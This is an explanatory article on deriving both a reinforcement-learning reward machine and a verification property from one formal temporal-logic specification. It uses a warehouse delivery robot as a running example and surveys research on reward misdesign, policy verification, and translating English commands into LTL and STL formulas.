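# Turning a natural-language task into a formal reward model shared by reinforcement learning and verification

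## One task statement for learning and for verification

The instruction "deliver the package while avoiding collisions" can guide both a reinforcement learning program and a verifier. In reinforcement learning, an agent, here a warehouse robot, improves by trial and error, and it needs a number after every step that measures how well that step went. A verifier is a program that proves or refutes statements about a system's behaviour, and it needs a property that each run of the robot either meets or fails. Neither program can use the English sentence directly. An engineer can translate it twice, once into a reward and once into a property, or can write a single formal specification, a mathematical statement of which behaviours count as success, and derive the reward and the property from that.

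The single specification comes from formal methods, which software engineers use to state what a program must do and to prove that it does it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys how roboticists have adopted these techniques to train robots and to check them after training, both of which start from the specification.

### What the learner works with

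Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a finite set of states that includes an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition probability for every combination of state, action and next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In the warehouse, a state might record where the robot is, whether it still carries the package and where the nearest worker is. An action might be a move forward or a turn.

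A run is the sequence of states and actions produced as the robot acts. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. A general policy takes the whole run so far and returns a probability for each action, while a positional policy uses only the current state. The difference matters for tasks that depend on past events, because a robot that sees only its current position cannot tell whether it hit something two minutes ago.

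The learner does not know the transition probabilities. It has a simulator, which may be the physical robot itself, with two operations: reset, which returns to the initial state, and step, which takes an action and draws the next state at random according to the hidden probabilities. Each transition also yields a reward. The learner seeks the policy with the highest expected discounted return, where the discounted return of a run is

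r₀ + gamma · r₁ + gamma² · r₂ + …

and gamma, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With gamma at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, which tilts the learner towards fast routes. Packages and collisions appear nowhere in this apparatus except through the numbers.

### What the verifier works with

A specification starts from atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at any moment. The delivery task has two, d (the package is delivered) and c (a collision occurs). A labelling function maps each state of the environment to the set of propositions that hold there. A delivery without a collision then becomes a sequence of labels, with the empty set at every step while the robot is on its way and {d} when it arrives.

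Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, makes statements about such sequences. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always").
- p U q: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it ("until").

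The operators can be nested. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, stay out of the conference room while people are using it, and look into the break room at least once. The recurring visits become G F o₁ and G F o₂, which means that at every moment a further visit to each office still lies ahead. A reward function cannot express "again and again" as directly. The delivery sentence is simpler. It becomes (not c) U d if only collisions before delivery count, or (F d) and (G not c) if later collisions count too.

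A run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. A policy in a random environment can produce many different runs, so the natural measure is the satisfaction probability, the probability that a run of the policy satisfies the formula. Alur and colleagues use this probability as the value of a policy when the task is a formula. Some verifiers apply a stricter test. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives a definition for LTL under which a policy fails if any possible run violates the formula, however improbable that run is.

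### The two aisles

Suppose the robot can reach the drop-off point by two routes. It chooses one at the start and cannot switch. The run ends when the robot delivers the package or has a collision, which leaves the package undelivered.

| | Steps to delivery | Collision risk for the whole aisle | Probability of delivery without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 5 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Long aisle | 20 | 1% | 0.99 |

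The last column gives the satisfaction probability, which is the same for both formulas above because nothing happens after delivery. Both routes fail the strict test because each has some run that ends in a collision. If the satisfaction probability only has to be at least 0.95, the long aisle passes and the short one fails.

Suppose an engineer writes the reward by hand: 10 points for a delivery, minus 10 for a collision, and minus 0.2 per step to discourage delay. Assume no discounting, and that the step penalty covers the aisle's full length whatever the outcome. The short aisle then earns on average 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 10 − 5 × 0.2 = 7.0 points, and the long aisle 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 − 20 × 0.2 = 5.8. A learner that works perfectly therefore takes the short aisle, at ten times the collision risk, and the verifier rejects the result. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the averages are 7.5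 and 7.8, so the long aisle scores higher. The preferred aisle changes at a penalty of 0.12, a threshold that is not apparent from the three weights.

The engineer may value fifteen saved steps more than avoiding nine extra collisions in every hundred trips. In that case, the learner has done what it should, and the property needs correcting because it leaves out time. Either way, the reward and the property describe different tasks.

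### How far hand-written rewards drift

Published reward functions show the same problem at a larger scale. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) closely examined ten papers on learning to drive. For nine of them, they could work out the total reward for an imagined trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway, and for one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total.

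Knox and colleagues then computed, for all nine reward functions, how frequent crashes would have to be before staying parked earned as much as driving. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving earned more until the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American 16- to 17-year-old. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.) It is striking that the flaw was published so often, since the calculation needs only arithmetic on the reward function and no training run. As for the cause, all eight author teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had set the weights by trial and error, training an agent, watching it and adjusting the weights until the behaviour looked right.

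The practice is still not easy. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a standard task in which a craft must land between two flags. Participants saw pairs of video clips and which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Five of them could check, pair by pair, whether their weights gave the expert's choice the higher return. They averaged 50 adjustments, and agents trained on their final rewards reached the landing pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a single score for overall agreement with the expert. They averaged 44 adjustments, and their agents reached the pad in 63% of trials. The percentages are rough because the groups were small. Still, these were specialists who were given the list of features and a task that can be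 described in a paragraph, and most of the rewards they produced without the score did not get the craft onto the pad.

### Training first, verifying later

If the reward is unreliable, a verifier can at least inspect the finished policy. Marzari and colleagues describe the usual pipeline, which takes a trained policy and a safety property and returns a counterexample, a guarantee or a map of the unsafe region. This pipeline does find faults, but only after training, when the options for fixing them are limited.

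In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks to steer a wheeled robot to a target without a map. Their conventional, hand-written reward gave points for progress towards the target, +1 for arrival and −1 for a collision, and subtracted a small amount for each step. They kept 780 networks, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training, so success rate barely distinguished them. Then they ran a verifier on six properties. For the three that concerned collisions, the verifier searched for a sensor reading, within set bounds, that showed an obstacle ahead and a free direction to the side but for which the network still drove forward. It found one for 752 of the 780 networks. The other three properties concerned turning on the spot forever, and only two networks passed all six.

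A success rate of 96% rules out regular crashes by the 752 robots. The reward counted collisions on the paths the robot took, while the verifier searched every reading within the bounds, including rare ones, so "collision" meant something different in each. The faults were still real, since Amir and colleagues reproduced unwanted behaviour on the physical robot.

Their remedy was to discard the networks that failed. That works if some network in the pool passes, and here two in 780 did. Otherwise the engineer has a counterexample and the reward that led to it, and must guess which weight to change before training again. The same experiments also show how much a single check at the end of training can miss. Amir and colleagues had saved each network at five stages of training, giving 52 families per algorithm, and looked for networks that avoided endless turning at one stage but not at a later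 one. They counted 21 such reversals for one of the three training algorithms, 10 for another and 1 for the third. More training had made those networks worse in this respect, and the success rate did not show it.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still follows the same order four years later. He and colleagues gave the learner a separate safety cost of one point for every step spent less than 0.5 metres from an obstacle. After training, they checked at each state along the robot's recorded paths whether the actions the network might choose if the sensors were slightly wrong would keep the robot more than 0.4 metres from obstacles. The method with the lowest average cost, 1.17, passed at 97.4% of states. Their own method had a higher cost, 1.52, but passed at 99.1%.

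They conclude that average cost alone is a poor guide to safety. That is fair, but the evidence is thinner than the two rankings suggest. The costs vary by about 1.5 from one training run to the next, far more than the gap between the methods. A baseline with no safety cost passed at 98.4% of states, ahead of the low-cost method, although it collided in 15% of episodes and the low-cost method in only 4%. The share of states passed is evidently a poor measure of the share of safe trips. The formal guarantee also covers only the range of actions the network can output; for the collision check, He and colleagues simulated nine sample actions from that range. The experiment therefore measures safety in at least three ways (cost, collision rate and share of states passed), and they rank the methods differently. He and colleagues leave the use of the verifier's results as a training signal to future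 work.

A policy can pass verification without being checked against its actual task. A task such as "deliver the package" concerns a whole run, but Marzari and colleagues point out that the most mature verification tools examine one decision at a time, and that a policy that is robust at every step can still go wrong over a long run as small errors add up.

### One specification, checked while the agent learns

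In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) calls the practice of training first and verifying later "conceptually unsatisfactory and computationally brittle", especially when the environment and goals keep changing. The paper illustrates its proposed alternative with a package-delivery agent that must avoid workers and other robots in a busy warehouse.

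A person writes a specification, or a language model drafts one. Software converts the specification, such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", into a reward model that determines the learner's rewards. During learning, a verifier checks whether the policy meets the same specification. If traffic in the warehouse shifts and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier's result can block a risky change to the policy or send the robot to collect data where the model is weak.

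The learner and the verifier share a world model, a learned model of how the environment behaves. The verifier Delgrange has in mind is a model checker, which computes whether, or with what probability, a model meets a specification. A model checker needs an explicit model with states and probabilities, but the learner has only a simulator. So the agent builds a compact model from its experience, learns its policy on that model's states, and passes the model to the verifier.

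However, the verdict now applies to the world model, which may differ from the warehouse. Delgrange gives the example of a robot that trains mostly in the main corridor, then discovers a rarely used shortcut with a high reward. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. The proposed safeguard is a two-part certificate that covers whether the policy meets the specification and how closely the model matches the environment. If there is too little data on the shortcut, the verifier should mark it as uncertified. This safeguard depends on estimating the model's error well, and Delgrange concedes that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the robot's behavior stays fixed, although it changes during learning.

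Delgrange suggests using safe policy improvement to decide when to accept a new policy. This method keeps every world model consistent with the data so far and accepts a change only if it is an improvement under all of them. It works for small problems with stored data, but work on extending it to large neural networks is at an early stage.

Under the proposal, when a corridor is blocked and part of the original specification no longer applies, a language model would revise the specification and write a small program describing the changed warehouse. The verifier would check that program and return counterexamples, and the language model would try again. Delgrange warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent, repeated checks may be slow, and errors may grow as the specification drifts from one revision to the next.

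All this is a research agenda. The paper appeared in the track for speculative ideas at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, and contains no experiments of its own. It relies on earlier work on separate parts, such as world models with a measurable error, and whether the parts work together is an open question. The paper also combines two ideas that an engineer could adopt separately. Deriving the reward and the property from a single specification would remove the mismatch that the step penalty caused in the aisle example, even if verification happened only at the end. Verifying during training with a hand-written reward would reveal the mismatch sooner but not remove it.

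### From the sentence to the verdict

Deriving the reward from a formula predates Delgrange's paper, and Alur and colleagues describe the method most work follows. An engineer translates the English sentence into an LTL formula over d and c and supplies the labelling function that links those letters to states or sensor readings. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels one by one and tracks progress on the task. Attaching rewards to the automaton's transitions gives a reward machine. The program runs the automaton alongside the environment, and each state of this product records both the robot's position and its progress on the task. A standard learning algorithm then looks for the policy that collects the most reward in the product, measured as a discounted return or a long-run average per step. To check the result, a verifier combines the same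 formula's automaton with a model of the environment under the learned policy and computes the satisfaction probability, which is 0.90 if the robot has learned to take the short aisle and 0.99 if it has learned to take the long one. Which aisle it learns to take depends on how faithfully the rewards represent the formula, and Alur and colleagues say that the total reward only "roughly" captures whether the automaton accepts the run.

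## From an English sentence to a temporal-logic formula

An engineer who knows LTL can write a formula for the delivery task in a minute, but most people who give robots instructions don't know LTL. Researchers have therefore long tried to automate this step, at first with fixed sentence templates and more recently with language models, some of which skip the formula and write a reward machine directly. The formula has to be more exact than an ordinary translation, because the learner and the verifier have nothing else to work from and can't guess what the writer meant, as a person reading a clumsy translation can. Any error in the formula therefore affects both.

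### Placeholders, structure, propositions

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of formalizing a sentence, such as "deliver the package while avoiding collisions", into lifting, translation and grounding.

1. Lifting finds the phrases that name facts and puts a placeholder in place of each. The sentence becomes "prop_1 while avoiding prop_2", where prop_1 stands for "deliver the package" and prop_2 for "collisions".
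2. Translation turns the placeholder sentence into a formula, for example (not prop_2) U prop_1.
3. Grounding replaces each placeholder with a proposition that the robot's software can evaluate. Here prop_1 becomes d and prop_2 becomes c, which gives (not c) U d.

With placeholders, the middle step no longer depends on the task's domain. "Do this while avoiding that" has the same structure in a warehouse, a kitchen or a harbour, so a model can learn the structure from examples in any of them.

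Even this short sentence is ambiguous, because "avoiding" could belong to the formula's structure, as above, or to a proposition. A translator that treats "avoiding collisions" as one phrase needs a proposition for it, and the delivery task has none. English and colleagues deliberately test this ambiguity in a search-and-rescue task where "avoid" is the name of an action, because elsewhere the word usually means "always not". Grounding also gets harder as the vocabulary grows. In their warehouse test, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock), and a "glass for alcoholic beverage" is a wine_glass.

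### Until delivery, or always

The second step involves an easily missed choice between two formulas. The until reading, (not c) U d, allows collisions after the delivery, while the always reading, (F d) and (G not c), forbids them. A robot that delivers at step 5 and hits a shelf at step 8 satisfies the until reading and violates the always reading.

In the two-aisle example, the two formulas gave the same probabilities because the run ended at delivery. Now suppose the robot also drives back once along the same aisle, and the return trip has the same risk as the trip out, regardless of how the trip out went.

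| | Until reading | Always reading |
|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 |
| Long aisle | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 |

If the satisfaction probability must be at least 0.95, the long aisle still passes and the short one still fails. If it must be at least 0.985, the long aisle passes under the until reading but fails under the always reading. The gap between the two readings' probabilities widens with each further trip. After 20 trips along the long aisle, counting each direction separately, the probability is about 0.82 under the always reading but still 0.99 under the until reading, because the until reading covers only what happens up to the first delivery.

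The English sentence is ambiguous between the two readings. "While" suggests that only the delivery matters, but a warehouse manager would be unlikely to accept a robot that damages a shelf on the way back. Every run that satisfies the always reading also satisfies the until reading, so a robot built for the always reading is safe under either.

A third formula, (not c) W d, looks almost identical but is much worse, because the "weak until" operator, W, does not require d ever to happen. A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies this formula with probability 1.

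### How the translators work

nl2spec, which Cosler and colleagues published in 2023, keeps a person in the loop. A language model proposes a formula together with sub-translations, each of which pairs a phrase with a fragment of the formula, and the user can correct a fragment without rewriting the whole. If the model paired "avoiding collisions" with G not c, a user who cared only about the outward trip could see that and change it. The input has to come with a dictionary that links phrases to propositions, so nl2spec leaves lifting and grounding to someone else.

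NL2TL, by Chen and colleagues (2023), automates the lifting. A general language model replaces phrases with placeholders, so that "You have an apple until you eat it" becomes "prop1 until prop2". A smaller model trained for the task then translates the result into a formula. Lang2LTL, by Liu and colleagues (2023), takes a similar approach to robot commands and links the phrases to places represented in the robot's planner.

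The weakness of this design is that a chat model does not copy text faithfully. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows GPT-4o dropping the word "eventually", which is an operator in a temporal formula, while inserting placeholders, presumably because the sentence reads better without it. The paper's system, GraFT, therefore has a model label the words of the original sentence instead of rewriting it. Each word gets the number of the fact it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. Two phrases for the same thing can share a number, as "asset" and "it" do in "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there".

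GraFT then constrains the second model, which writes the formula piece by piece. After "G", for instance, LTL grammar allows a proposition, a "not" or an opening bracket, but no "and". GraFT sets the probability of every forbidden piece to zero during both training and use. This leaves at most 20 of the roughly 32,000 pieces in the vocabulary at each step. On three sets of robot commands, this raised accuracy by 5.5% on average over earlier systems, and by 14.1% when the test commands came from a different domain than the training data. The grammar guarantees that the formula is well formed, but not that it matches the English sentence. It would also allow "G c", which orders the robot to collide at every step.

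*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) adds checks for the crudest failures of meaning. Its model first writes an intermediate language that uses words such as "always" and "until" in place of symbols, and a fixed program converts this into LTL. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, then tests whether the formula is satisfiable (some run could meet it) and non-trivial (some run could violate it). A repair module tries to fix any formula that fails. Training also uses these checks as a reward, which goes up when the output converts cleanly and when the formula passes, and goes down when the formula needs repair. The reward doesn't measure whether the formula matches the sentence, but dropping this stage of training cut the share of correct formulas from 27.8% to 18.2%.

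### What "accurate" can mean

Published accuracies for this task range from 100% down to 2%, largely because they measure different things.

The simplest score marks a formula as correct if it matches the reference symbol by symbol, perhaps with some allowance for order. This is too strict, since it would reject `(F d) and (not F c)` when the reference is `(F d) and (G not c)`, even though the two mean the same thing. A weaker measure, syntactic correctness, checks only whether the output is a legal formula.

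Logical equivalence is a better test. Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same runs satisfy them. A program such as Spot can check this by looking for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other. In the delivery example, every run that satisfies the always reading also satisfies the until reading, but a run that delivers first and collides later satisfies only the until reading. The two readings are therefore not equivalent, and a benchmark that uses one as its reference will mark the other as wrong.

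Equivalence between formulas with placeholders still doesn't show that the grounding is correct. A translator could produce the right structure but swap the propositions, giving (F c) and (G not d), which means "collide at some point and never deliver".

English and colleagues built a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, to measure the steps separately. They took 43 pairs of sentence and formula patterns, 36 of them from the nl2spec project, and filled them with actions and objects from three settings, including the warehouse. NL2TL's translation model produced an equivalent formula for 100% of the warehouse sentences when the correct placeholders were already in place. They then asked language models to match phrases to propositions. The best warehouse result was 34.4% of individual propositions correct, with all propositions correct in only 13.0% of sentences. They report 46.2% for the whole chain, using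 the best component at each step.

Those last two figures do not fit together well, since a formula with a wrong proposition should not count as correct. The models in the grounding test were also small and are now dated, the strongest being GPT-4.1-mini, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The ranking of difficulty is more credible because Quansah and Bonnah independently found that general-purpose models failed mainly at grounding, often by using propositions that did not exist in the given domain.

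VLTL-Bench also offers a test that needs no reference formula. Each sentence comes with one run that should satisfy the formula and one that should violate it, and a translation passes if it classifies both correctly. The results nearly match those from comparing formulas, and English and colleagues suggest using the test as a substitute. That may work for their 43 patterns, but the delivery sentence shows how the test can miss an error. A natural pair of runs would be a delivery with no collision and a delivery after a collision, and the formulas for both readings classify these runs correctly. Only a run with a collision after the delivery separates the two readings, so whoever picks the runs has to think of including one.

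### Harder sentences, lower scores

Quansah and Bonnah tested NeuroNL2LTL on requirements from thirteen fields, such as aerospace and medical devices, each with a list explaining what the propositions mean. An output counted as correct only if it was equivalent to the reference formula using the domain's own propositions, so a grounding error counted as a failure. Of its outputs, 93.7% were syntactically correct and 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. NL2TL, which had a perfect score on warehouse sentences, reached 6.8% here, and Lang2LTL reached 2.1%. Quansah and Bonnah acknowledge that the test put both systems at a disadvantage, because they were designed for simpler commands and could not use the list. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 15% with five worked examples in the prompt, but both models date from 2024.

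The types of error are more informative than the ranking. The conversion step and the checks for satisfiability and non-triviality caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas. The rest looked sensible but had a different meaning from the original sentence, and they made up more than half of the system's output. Quansah and Bonnah sorted 100 of them by hand. In 41, an operator covered too much or too little of the sentence, as when (p U q) implies r replaces p U (q implies r). In 28, the model had confused similar operators, typically "until" and "weak until". The mistake that would let the delivery robot stay in its dock is therefore common, and checking for contradictions will not find it.

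Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, give the clearest picture of how newer models perform. They randomly generated 1,475 formulas, with up to 80 operators and propositions each, used fixed rules to turn them into stiff English, and had three language models paraphrase the sentences. The propositions stayed abstract, so the test covers structure but not grounding. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent formula for 69.0% of the sentences and GPT-5.5 for 66.8%. Accuracy was lower for larger formulas and those with more deeply nested temporal operators.

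The way Bayat and colleagues checked the paraphrases probably inflated these scores. They inspected a paraphrase by hand only if none of the models had translated it correctly, and rewrote it if it was faulty. These rewrites covered 29.3% of the paraphrases and raised the average score by about ten percentage points. The corrections may all have been justified, but a faulty paraphrase would have escaped inspection if any model happened to turn it into the reference formula, so the procedure could hardly lower a score. Notably, three language models often failed when asked only to reword a sentence and keep its meaning.

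Bayat and colleagues also ran the models on the patterns from VLTL-Bench, which are much simpler. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.2% (32 out of 42), while the small model inside NL2TL scored 100%. A likely reason is that the reference formulas follow conventions that a model can learn from training data but not from the sentence itself. For example, the reference formula for one sentence of the form "if A holds and B holds next, then C holds in the step after" starts with "globally", so the rule applies at every moment and not just at the start. This is a reasonable reading, but the sentence doesn't state it, so a literal translation is marked wrong. Some of Claude's errors may therefore be disagreements about what the sentences mean, as with the two delivery readings.

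Sometimes nobody can tell whether a translation is right. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a paper on generating hardware circuits from specifications, the team wrote English descriptions of 57 demanding specifications and had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate them back into formal ones (autoformalisation). On average over three runs, 12.7 of the 57 translations still contained syntax errors after three attempts. Spot proved 9.3 equivalent to the original and 8.7 not equivalent. For the other 26.3, it reached the 30-minute time limit or ran out of memory. Accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 62%, depending on the undecided cases.

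The team then had the model design a circuit from each translated specification and checked the circuits with a model checker. An average of 33.7 circuits met the translated specification, but only 25.7 of those also met the original. The team concludes that shifts in meaning are not a dominant problem, noting that a translation that is not equivalent to the original can be stricter and so still lead to a correct circuit. The result looks more worrying for verification, because about a quarter of the circuits that met the translation did not meet the original.

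### Thresholds and deadlines

LTL has no clock and no measurements. "Deliver within 30 seconds and stay half a metre away from people" needs both. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides them. Its basic statements compare measured quantities with thresholds, as in "clearance > 0.5", and its temporal operators carry time bounds, so that F_[0,15] p means that p holds at some point within the next 15 time units. (Because its statements rest on numbers, STL can also supply a graded reward.)

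Each number in the sentence is another place where the translation can go wrong. If one step of the warehouse robot lasts 2 seconds, "within 30 seconds" means within 15 steps. The short aisle takes 5 steps, so it meets this bound, but the long aisle takes 20. The satisfaction probability for delivering in time without a collision is therefore 0.90 for the short aisle and 0 for the long one. If the translator omits the conversion and writes 30 as the bound, the long aisle's probability returns to 0.99 and it ranks above the short aisle.

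*RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the translator. It starts with an 8-billion-parameter language model already trained on pairs of sentences and formulas, then trains it further on a weighted sum of four scores: whether the formula contains the right basic statements, whether it resembles the original sentence when another model translates it back into English, whether its length is close to that of the reference formula, and how much text it shares with that reference. The share of correct formulas rose from 49.6% to 68.4% on one dataset and from 28.5% to 59.9% on another.

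The reward has the same flaw as the hand-written ones for robots, because it adds up proxies with weights that someone chose. The largest weight, 0.35, goes to length. In one example of the errors Fang and colleagues want to remove, the sentence says that a signal "remains" below a value, but the model writes F instead of G. This changes the formula's meaning but only one letter of its text, so the scores for length and shared text barely change. Their count of remaining errors in 100 formulas fits this, with 15 involving operators, 18 involving numerical values and only 6 involving wrong basic statements.

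*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 4-billion-parameter model that calls small programs to convert units, parse durations and evaluate expressions, instead of doing the arithmetic itself, and then assembles the formula from the results. A requirement to be above 10,000 feet and at 200 knots within half an hour becomes F_[0,1800] (altitude > 3048.0 and speed ≥ 102.89), in metres, seconds and metres per second. In training, the model is rewarded for correct intermediate steps up to the first mistake, and the reward is smaller if the final formula is wrong. This is meant to stop the model from earning reward for plausible steps that don't lead to a correct formula.

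Ye and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of their own, in English and Chinese, where 73% of the requirements call for some calculation. They scored the formulas automatically, by comparing their structure and numbers with the reference, and also had people judge a random sample of 100 per language for meaning. These are the results for English:

| | Match with the reference | Correct according to people |
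|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |

The specialised model is far ahead of the general ones on the automatic score, but level with them according to the human judges. Most of its apparent lead came from having learned the benchmark's conventions for writing formulas. On about 200 requirements that people had written without templates, the three systems again scored within three percentage points of each other, between 51% and 54%, so all three got nearly half of the formulas wrong. It is still worthwhile to match the large models with a small one that runs on a company's own hardware, particularly for firms that cannot send their requirements to an outside provider.

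Comparisons across papers need similar care. On an older dataset, Ye and colleagues list 81.4% for a simpler version of their system next to the 59.9% that Fang and colleagues had published for RESTL. Fang and colleagues define their score as an exact match of symbols, whereas Ye and colleagues ignore the order of terms joined by "and" and allow small numerical differences. The two papers also define "until" differently. Fang and colleagues require the first condition to still hold at the moment the second comes true, while Ye and colleagues require it to hold only up to that moment. If a robot must avoid the shelf until delivery and bumps into it at the instant of delivery, it fails under Fang and colleagues' definition but passes under Ye and colleagues'.

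### Asking the user, or declining

With error rates like these, a translation needs to be checked before a robot acts on the formula, and the most direct way is to ask the user. Bayat and colleagues translate sentences to build controllers, programs that steer a vehicle or machine so that it satisfies the formula. Before their software builds a controller, it turns the formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it. For the delivery task, the user would see either "not c holds until d holds" or something like "eventually d holds and always not c holds", with the propositions spelled out. Fixed rules matter because a language model might hide the difference that the user needs to notice. A language model adds an explanation, but the user confirms only the rule-based sentence. This check works well for a formula with two operators, but it is doubtful that anyone can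 reliably check the English version of a formula with 80 symbols.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds the formula in parts, accepting a part if the evidence for it clears a threshold and otherwise leaving the decision to a person. It sets the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that runs the model on examples with known answers and records its confidence in the correct ones. The threshold is guaranteed to keep the error rate on new sentences below a chosen level, provided they resemble those examples. In tests with unfamiliar kinds of task, where the guarantee no longer applies, GPT-4o as the main model and DeepSeek v3 as an auxiliary still did well with little human help.

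In *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026), the formula does not have to be equivalent to what the user meant, as long as it is at least as strict. The system asks a language model for the same translation many times, groups the logically equivalent answers, ranks the groups by size and joins the top k with "and". Suppose that for the delivery sentence, six of ten answers are the until reading and four are the always reading. With k = 1, the specification is the until reading, which is wrong if the user meant the always reading. With k = 2, it combines both readings, which amounts to the always reading and is safe whichever one the user meant.

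A larger k makes the specification stricter and so reduces the risk of violating the user's intention, but it also makes it harder to find any controller that complies. The system sets k with the help of n calibration examples for which the intended formula is known. An example counts as an error if the system issues a controller although the combined formula does not imply the intended one. The chosen k is the smallest for which

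(number of errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha,

where alpha is the risk that the user accepts. If alpha is 5%, then 99 examples allow four errors, and with fewer than 19 examples no k qualifies, even without a single error. In that case, the system declines every request. It also declines if the combined formula contradicts itself or if no controller can satisfy it on every run. In the two-aisle warehouse, it would therefore always decline, since neither aisle is free of risk.

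Bayat and Jungers prove that the probability of issuing a controller that violates the user's intention is at most alpha, provided that new requests resemble the calibration examples and the controller software is sound. They note that this is the joint probability that the system issues a controller and that the controller is wrong. The share of wrong controllers among those issued can be higher than alpha. If the system declines nine requests out of ten and alpha is 5%, up to half of the controllers it issues could be wrong.

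## From a formula to a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite automaton that keeps track of progress on the task and pays out a reward at every move. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from the observation that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner. Their definition has five parts:

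- U, a finite set of states in which the task is still open
- u₀, the initial state, which belongs to U
- F, a set of terminal states, in which the task is over
- δᵤ, the transition function, which takes the current state and a label and returns the next state
- δᵣ, the reward function, which takes the current state and a label and returns a number

Toro Icarte and colleagues call this version "simple", and it is enough for the delivery task, where δᵣ only has to return a number. In their general version, δᵣ returns a reward function for each machine state, so the reward can also depend on the robot's position and action.

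### The delivery machine

For the until reading, (not c) U d, three states are enough. The machine starts in carrying, and both delivered and collided are terminal.

| Current state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| carrying | neither d nor c | carrying | 0 |
| carrying | d, with or without c | delivered | 1 |
| carrying | c without d | collided | 0 |

The second row counts a delivery as a success even if the robot hits something in the same step. An engineer who prefers the stricter definition of "until" can change the row to "d without c" and send every collision to collided.

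Here are two runs along the short aisle, one that succeeds and one that ends in a collision at the third step:

| Step | Label | State after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful run** | | | |
| 1 to 4 | empty | carrying | 0 each time |
| 5 | {d} | delivered | 1 |
| **Failed run** | | | |
| 1 and 2 | empty | carrying | 0 each time |
| 3 | {c} | collided | 0 |

Without discounting, a successful run receives a total reward of 1 and a failed run receives 0. The average over many runs is therefore the satisfaction probability, 0.90 for the short aisle and 0.99 for the long one. Discounting complicates this because the long aisle's reward arrives fifteen steps later. A robot that never leaves its dock stays in the carrying state and receives no reward. Such a robot does satisfy the weak-until formula, whose automaton has the same states and transitions and differs only in that carrying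 also counts as success.

The machine must give the reward only when it enters the "delivered" state, or a robot parked at the drop-off point could keep collecting it. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) singles out machines of this type, which output 1 when they move into a final state from a different state and 0 otherwise.

### Running the machine alongside the warehouse

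Now suppose a collision only scrapes the robot, which can still drive to the drop-off point. Its last move into the drop-off point should earn 1 if it has had no collision and 0 if it has. The position and action are the same in both cases, so the reward depends on history and no function of position and action can give it correctly. Standard learning algorithms are designed for rewards that don't depend on history.

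The product removes the problem by adding the machine's state to the environment's. A product state is a pair (s, u), where s is the state of the warehouse and u the state of the machine. The actions stay the same. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is

p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L is the labelling function, here applied to a whole move. Once the machine is in a terminal state, it stays there and pays nothing more. The reward for any other move is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), which depends only on the current pair, the action and the next warehouse state. The last move now starts from (last position, carrying) in one case and from (last position, collided) in the other, and these are different states with different rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as it does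 with the warehouse and the machine kept separate.

The learner can use the product without knowing any probabilities. Alur and colleagues describe a simulator that takes one step in the environment, reads the label and looks up the machine's next state. Any standard algorithm then applies, such as Q-learning, which estimates the future return for each state and action and updates the estimate after each step. The learned policy depends only on the current environment state and machine state, so on the real robot the machine has to run alongside the policy as its memory.

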